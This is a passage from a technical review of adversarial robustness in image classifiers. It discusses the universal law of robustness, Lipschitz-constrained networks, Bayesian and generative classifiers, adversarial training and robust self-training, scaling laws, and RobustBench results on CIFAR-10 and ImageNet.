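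They compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. The estimate assumes 14 million images, but the usual ImageNet benchmark has about 1.3 million training images, which would lower it to between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

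The proven constants are too weak to support such predictions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit numbers. If 2% of ±1 labels have been flipped, the noise variance is about 0.078, and this version needs at least 3.8 million examples to guarantee anything with 95% confidence. The bound also contains a factor of $\epsilon/512$. With CIFAR-10's dimension and only as many parameters as examples, the minimum Lipschitz constant it gives is below 0.01, but any function that outputs +1 at one input and −1 at another one unit away has a constant of at least 2. The law is more useful for showing how the necessary number of parameters grows with the data than for calculating that number.

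Even a large enough model may not be smooth, because the law is only a lower bound. A larger class of models can contain smoother exact fits, but it usually still contains the steep ones, and the training procedure determines which one the learner finds. In the experiments of Vardi and colleagues, much wider networks were about as fragile as narrow ones. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law without label noise would have to account for how learning algorithms behave.

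Smoothness isn't enough for accuracy either, as their own construction shows. It has about $nd$ parameters and fits any labels $y_i$ by placing a smooth bump around each training input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g(\|x-x_i\|),$$

where $g$ falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. On a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, random points are about 1.4 apart, so each bump falls to 0 before it reaches another training input. The function therefore fits every label without being steep. But a new input is also about 1.4 from every training input, so the function outputs 0 there and makes no useful prediction.

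A large Lipschitz constant is equally inconclusive. Narang and colleagues point out that it guarantees only one place where a small change in the input greatly changes the output, whereas adversarial risk depends on how many inputs are close to an error.

### Training under a Lipschitz constraint

Researchers can also build the network so that every function it can represent has a small Lipschitz constant. Training then can't end at a steep function, whatever the optimizer's bias. A small constant is useless by itself, because dividing all of a network's outputs by 100 makes its constant 100 times smaller without changing a single label. The loss therefore also has to reward a large margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the gap between the highest output and the next highest:

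$$m(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x).$$

If the difference between any two outputs changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the input, no perturbation shorter than $m(x)/K$ can change the predicted label, where $m(x)$ is the margin. For instance, with $K=1$ and a margin of 0.2, no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this guarantee requires only a single run of the network, which is needed anyway to compute the outputs.

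It is hard to find a $K$ that is both small and close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. That constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If each of 32 layers can stretch some input by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 340, even if no input is stretched by every layer. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

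Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train orthogonal matrices directly. Each update produces another orthogonal matrix, apart from small numerical errors. The network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its values sideways or up and down, which doesn't change their overall length. Its nonlinear step takes absolute values. The largest version has 2 billion parameters.

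For these networks, researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of images that are classified correctly and have a guarantee covering the stated radius. The radius is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation. The table compares LipNeXt and BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
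|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

No future attack can lower these figures, unlike the results of tests such as AutoAttack. The guarantee assumes that the matrices are orthogonal, but numerical errors accumulate during training, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

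However, the radii are small. The usual limit of 8/255 per number allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than four times the largest radius in the table. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over the image, would change each number by only about 0.65 steps out of 255. These results therefore can't show whether the networks would do well in the usual test at 8/255.

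On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 49.3% and 37.6% for BRONet without generated images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1, which certified 22.4% of images. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, so demanding more robustness lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small data set. Adding generated training images raised certified accuracy at every radius for both LipNeXt and BRONet. The constraint rules out steep functions, but the learner still needs enough data to find a function with large margins on new images.

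### Modelling each class

A generative classifier changes the estimator more fundamentally. It estimates how the inputs of each class are distributed, instead of looking for a function that fits the labels. If $p_k(x)$ is the estimated density for class $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in that class, the classifier assigns a new input $x$ to the class with the largest $\pi_k\,p_k(x)$.

Changing which solution the learner prefers can prevent some of the fragility that gradient descent causes. On the data with 100 clusters, a generative learner could fit a round cloud of the same width to each cluster. It would then pick the class of the nearest cloud as the more likely one, and fooling it would take a change of about 14.1, compared with 2 for the network that averages over clusters. The Bayes classifiers that Richardson and Weiss calculated for synthetic faces work the same way, and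 they were much more robust than convolutional networks when all the clouds had the same small noise.

The classifiers in that experiment used the true distributions, which a learner would have to estimate. The averaging rule in Schmidt and colleagues' model is a generative classifier because it estimates the centre of each class. It needed more examples to become robust than to become accurate.

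Perfect estimates don't guarantee robustness either. In the two-number example of a useful but fragile feature, a generative classifier with the correct distributions would still rely mostly on the fragile number.

For photographs, a diffusion model can replace the class densities. The classifier adds random noise to an image, has the model remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the most accurate result. Averaging over many samples of noise makes the comparison more reliable but also makes the classifier harder to attack properly. An attack that computes gradients from a single noise sample may fail even though adversarial examples exist.

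### Averaging over many fits

A Bayesian neural network uses many parameter settings instead of one. It starts with a probability distribution over settings, called the prior, and updates it with the training data to obtain the posterior. To make a prediction, the network averages the predictions of settings drawn from the posterior. If the settings make errors on different inputs, the average might avoid those errors, and disagreement between settings could indicate that an input is unusual.

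In the wave model, this averaging changes nothing. If the prior gives each coefficient a normal distribution whose variance matches the feature's weight, the average of all the exact fits is the minimum-norm interpolator, so the Bayesian learner has the same dips beside the training points. Averaging doesn't remove the dips because they come from the feature weights, which all the fits share, and it removes only errors that differ between fits.

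Several studies of real networks had nevertheless claimed that Bayesian averaging makes them robust. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code behind some of these claims and found implementation errors. The evidence of robustness disappeared once they corrected the errors. They accept one theoretical argument behind the claims, that with unlimited data, the gradients attackers rely on vanish for inputs that resemble the data. But they found no sign of this protection in the networks themselves.

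They also trained their own Bayesian networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four methods to approximate the posterior. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available, which is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters. Simple PGD attacks defeated the networks from all four methods.

Rejecting uncertain inputs didn't help. The networks failed to detect adversarial examples even when the attacker had tried to change only the label, not the uncertainty estimate. In another test, the networks had to distinguish familiar images from images of a different kind, such as handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. Attacks made them reject the familiar images.

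Feng and colleagues stress that an attack on a randomized classifier should target the loss of its average prediction. Averaging the gradients of separate predictions usually gives a weaker attack, which can make a fragile model look robust. The same applies to diffusion classifiers. In their 2024 review, Feng and colleagues concluded that only adversarial training had produced robustness that survived later attacks at the perturbation sizes researchers normally test.

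## Adversarial training and additional data

An ordinary learner minimizes its average loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training keeps the network, the labels and the optimizer, but minimizes the average loss after an adversary has altered each input. Only the rule for choosing a function changes, so adversarial training is a direct test of the estimation-centric explanation. All competitive models on RobustBench rely on it, according to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The learner solves

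$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\delta_i$ is the change to input $x_i$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with PGD. In the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random starting point within 8/255 of the original.
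2. Compute how the loss depends on every pixel value, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than 8/255 from the original, bring it back to that limit.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run ten times.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

An iteration costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one, by the estimate of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Most recent work uses the TRADES version, which minimizes

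$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+c\,L\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. The second term compares the network's two outputs and doesn't involve the label. A larger $c$ favours robustness over clean accuracy.

PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that training then minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it does not guarantee robustness.

### A penalty on the right norm

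For a linear rule with coefficients $w$, the inner maximum has an exact formula. The adversary can lower the score $y\,w\cdot x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, so for any loss $\ell$ that falls as the score rises,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\ell\big(y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

In linear regression with squared error, the worst loss the adversary can cause is $\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$. Adversarial training therefore penalizes $\|w\|_*$, the norm that measures vulnerability to this particular adversary. If the adversary can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$, this norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is also what the lasso, a standard method for finding rules that use few inputs, penalizes. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*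 (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) credits this connection to Xu and colleagues.

In the earlier example with 99 numbers, the absolute values of the coefficients from gradient descent add up to 0.98, while the true rule has a single coefficient of 0.5. Both rules fit the training example exactly, so their worst-case squared losses are $(0.98\varepsilon)^2$ and $(0.5\varepsilon)^2$. For any radius $\varepsilon$ below 2, no rule has a lower worst-case loss than the true one, so adversarial training finds it. The training changes only which exact fit the learner selects. If the adversary had a Euclidean limit, the penalty would be on the Euclidean norm, and the learner would select the minimum-norm fit again.

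### Removing the dips in the wave model

Adversarial training also repairs the wave model. Suppose an attack finds the lowest point on either side of each training point in the fragile example. The learner adds these points to its training set with the correct label of +1, then recomputes the minimum-norm fit with the same features and weights. The constant's share of the fit rises from 0.09 to 0.30 and the lowest value from −0.12 to about 0.14, so the classifier makes no errors anywhere.

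Further rounds would bring the fit closer to the constant function. At a radius of $1/n$, the neighbourhoods of the training points cover the whole interval, so only the constant function has zero adversarial training loss.

Reweighting the features in this model required knowing which feature was right, whereas adversarial training requires knowing only that the label doesn't change within the radius. The altered copies have much the same effect as new examples. Training on 300 evenly spaced points would also have removed all the errors, but it would have required 200 more labels.

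### How robust training can worsen clean error

On photographs, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. This may be because no classifier is both accurate and robust, as when two classes touch, or because the model class is too simple to contain such a classifier. In either case, no amount of data would remove the loss of accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that accuracy can fall even when neither explanation applies.

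In their smallest example, each input has three numbers and the true output is $x_1+x_3$. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with an output of 1. The adversary may add or subtract (1, 1, −1), or any fraction of it, which never changes the true output. Robust training therefore adds the altered input (1, 1, 0), also with an output of 1. With or without this added example, the learner picks the minimum-norm fit.

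To calculate the errors, suppose the three numbers are independent and each have a mean of zero, $x_1$ is normally distributed with a mean square of 1, and $x_2$ has a mean square of 9.

| Learner | Coefficients | Clean squared error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Robust training | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
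| True rule | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Robust training lowers the error under attack but makes the clean error two and a half times as large, even though the true rule fits both training inputs and is perfectly robust. The altered input correctly constrains the first two coefficients to add up to 1, but one extra input can't determine how to divide the 1 between them. The minimum-norm rule divides it equally, because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. But $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$, so a wrong coefficient on $x_2$ adds nine times as much error as an equally wrong coefficient on $x_1$.

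Adding altered copies of the training inputs can increase clean error here only if there is too little data and the learner has an unsuitable preference among the models that fit it. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that clean error can't increase if the inputs vary equally in every direction, because the norm that the learner minimizes then also measures clean error. It also can't increase if the training inputs and their altered copies together determine every coefficient.

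*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses a curve-fitting example to show how robust training can increase error on clean inputs. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs come from its first few steps. With only a few points, ordinary training fits a straight line that follows the overall slope and has low error. Robust training requires the fit to be flat around each training input, and the smoothest curve that does this bends away from the staircase where training inputs are rare. The resulting gap in clean error shrinks as the sample grows. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap between adversarial and ordinary training also shrank with more labelled images. They infer that it could disappear with unlimited data, but they are extrapolating from at most 50,000 images.

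### Robust self-training

The example also suggests a remedy. Unlabelled inputs would be enough to show the learner that $x_2$ varies more than $x_1$. Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues and two other groups proposed in 2019, uses them in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and let it label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second classifier adversarially on both sets.

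In the three-number example, the second learner must fit the labelled example and must not react to the adversary's change. Of the rules that do both, it chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary learner's. The resulting rule, shown in the third row of the table, is better than the ordinary rule even on clean inputs, because the requirement not to react to the adversary is correct and the learner now uses it sensibly. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method's clean error never exceeds that of the ordinary fit, and its error under attack equals its clean error.

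Experiments with the method used CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from the larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. All the networks were WideResNet-28-10s, and the attack was PGD with 20 steps at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
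| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The second row matters to the dispute between estimation and sample size because training on eleven times as many images did not make an ordinary learner more robust, but improved an adversarial learner's robustness by nearly 13 points. The sample gap that Schmidt and colleagues described may well be real, but more data of this kind does not narrow it unless the training objective also changes.

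On photographs, extra training images only partly remove the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points compared with ordinary training when no extra images were used, and by 4.6 points when they were.

How much clean accuracy a model loses in becoming robust depends on the perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues also let the adversary rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 94.6% and a robust accuracy of 0.2%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised both, to 95.0% and 73.9%, and self-training raised them further, to 95.8% and 75.1%.

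### Bias and variance

Yu and colleagues separated the clean error of adversarially trained networks into bias and variance. Variance is how much the prediction for an image changes with the training set, and bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many training sets. For squared error, the two add up to the total. To estimate the variance, they split the training set in half, trained a network on each half and compared the outputs.

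They repeated this for perturbation radii from 0 to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and up to 16/255 on CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet. Bias rose steadily with the radius and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could no longer fit all the perturbed training images.

This result rules out some explanations, including the idea that adversarial training hurts accuracy mainly by making the decision boundary jagged and dependent on the sample. If that were true, variance should keep rising with the radius. The pattern also occurred in logistic regression on synthetic data, so it doesn't require a deep network. But the pattern vanished when Yu and colleagues added random noise to the training images once, at the start, instead of adding new noise at every step.

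A large bias here can result from a shortage of data, not only from a limit of the model or the task. The training sets all have the same size, so any mistake that every sample of that size leads to counts as bias. In the three-number example, training always uses the same input, so the whole clean error of 2.5 is bias, yet it would disappear with enough data.

Early stopping lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias, and wider networks lowered only the variance. Unlabelled images and pre-trained networks both lowered the bias. Yu and colleagues expect more from these last two remedies, because bias is the larger part of the error.

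### Generated images

Suitable unlabelled photographs are hard to find in large numbers, so later work replaced them with artificial ones. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set, then adversarially trained a classifier on up to 50 million images that the model generated. Their method reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues call it arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting.

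The diffusion model in this recipe is trained on no real photographs beyond the usual training set, so the gain can't come from new information, apart from what the generator's design assumes about images. The 50,000 original photographs must already have contained enough information to reach about 70% robustness, but direct adversarial training failed to extract it. This is some of the strongest evidence that a large part of the adversarial risk on CIFAR-10 comes from the learner.

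Generated images may help for the same reason as unlabelled ones in the staircase example, by showing the learner how inputs vary between and beyond the labelled examples. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven generator settings and found that higher-quality images led to a lower loss for the same amount of computation. They measured quality by a standard score of how closely generated images match the distribution of real ones. One of their networks, trained on generated images alone, still reached 71.7%.

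Huang and colleagues use the same diffusion model's internal activations as well as its images. During adversarial training, an additional loss term pushes the classifier's internal representation of a perturbed image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The activations aren't robust enough to replace adversarial training, because a linear classifier on top of them withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive with an adversarially trained one.

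### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost always showing each image once. They then fitted the loss with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. With good images, the best use of a larger computing budget was to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

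Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their training data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy on the same computing budget as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%. A much larger training run produced a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which is still the highest on the RobustBench leaderboard. That network processed 500 million images during training, 300 million of them distinct.

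The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The largest training run had used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and the exact ceiling is highly uncertain.

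A small experiment with people gives the ceiling some independent support. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify the altered versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%. The team judged 727 altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

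Those shared mistakes are a sign that the network's robustness is real. A perturbation that fools an ordinary network looks like faint grain, but fooling this one sometimes required changing the image so that people also mistook it for a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

Neither human figure measures how robust people are. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed for human vision might fool people more often. There were also only three participants, all of whom worked on the project.

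### The best results and their cost

In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard, tested with AutoAttack.

| Data set | Perturbation limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
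| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The model in the first row is a WideResNet-94-16, the same architecture as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. An adapted attack reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below that network's. The figure for the ImageNet model, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, may also be too high, since an adapted attack could lower it.

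The newest model Bunzel found on any of the leaderboards dates from 2024. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 63.1% to 73.71% over the previous five years, although the earlier figure was measured against a weaker attack. Huang and colleagues reported improvements in 2026, but for networks smaller than the record holder.

None of the 186 models matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. Part of the difference arises because the best ordinary models use newer architectures. Defended models were on average less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture, by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

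On CIFAR-10, the most robust models are also more accurate than average on clean images, so robustness and clean accuracy are not simply at odds. The average clean accuracy of all 98 defended models at 8/255 is 87.5%, while that of the ten most robust is 93.65%. Larger networks and more data improved both robustness and clean accuracy, as Raghunathan and colleagues' account would predict. The larger drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fits this account, because that data set has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. It doesn't prove the account, since 100 classes are also harder to tell apart than ten.

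### Perturbations that training did not include

A penalty on one norm gives limited protection against an adversary with a different limit, and defended deep networks have the same weakness. Hagai and Weiss tested a defended CIFAR-10 model from the leaderboard against an adversary that could change the image by a total Euclidean length of 1.74, instead of changing each number by up to 8/255. The model's robust accuracy was below 5%. Some drop was inevitable because the new adversary is much stronger, as the comparison with nearest neighbour showed.

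Training against both adversaries at once did not solve the problem. On the two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, a version of TRADES that used both kinds of perturbation reached 28.6% under the Euclidean limit, compared with 27.9% for training on the per-number limit alone. On MNIST, it reached only 5.8% under the per-number limit, while plain TRADES reached 97.1%. Such a large drop suggests that training failed because its settings were unsuitable, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether one network can resist both adversaries.

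*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a broader test with a similar result, in which Dai and colleagues attacked 16 defended models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When they counted only the worst result for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. The strongest of these attacks may go well beyond what a defender could withstand, in which case the result exaggerates the models' weakness to small perturbations.

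Adversarial training also leaves a gap for changes that don't fit any norm. Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images, without changing their brightness, brought the accuracy of convolutional networks below 10%. Training on a particular change can help a great deal, as it did with rotations, but this requires someone to anticipate the change.

### Estimation error or a limit of the task

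The record network misclassifies 26.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, and 6.3 points of that are errors it makes even on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would misclassify about 9.5% of the attacked images. If no classifier could do better than people, about 17 of the 26 points would be avoidable in principle. If only the errors on invalid images were unavoidable, the figure would be 19. Both figures are too high if people would also misclassify some of the images that the network got right.

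Most of the remaining gap therefore doesn't seem to be inherent in the task. It is harder to say whether it is estimation error in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that a WideResNet of this size can represent a classifier with 90% robust accuracy. In the scaling formula, part of the gap comes from the size of the network, part from the number of images and part from their quality. The last two parts come from the learning process, and better image generators would reduce them without new photographs.

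Learners also fail in different ways in different experiments. The CIFAR-10 networks of Yu and colleagues fitted nearly all their perturbed training images at moderate radii but did much worse on new ones. In the two-class tasks of Hagai and Weiss, TRADES classified only 74.6% of attacked training images correctly, about the same as its 73.4% on test images. Nearest neighbour classifies all of those training images correctly under the same perturbation limit, so a robust fit to them exists. More data would help networks like those of Yu and colleagues, but those in Hagai and Weiss's tasks first need a training procedure or architecture that can fit the data they already have.
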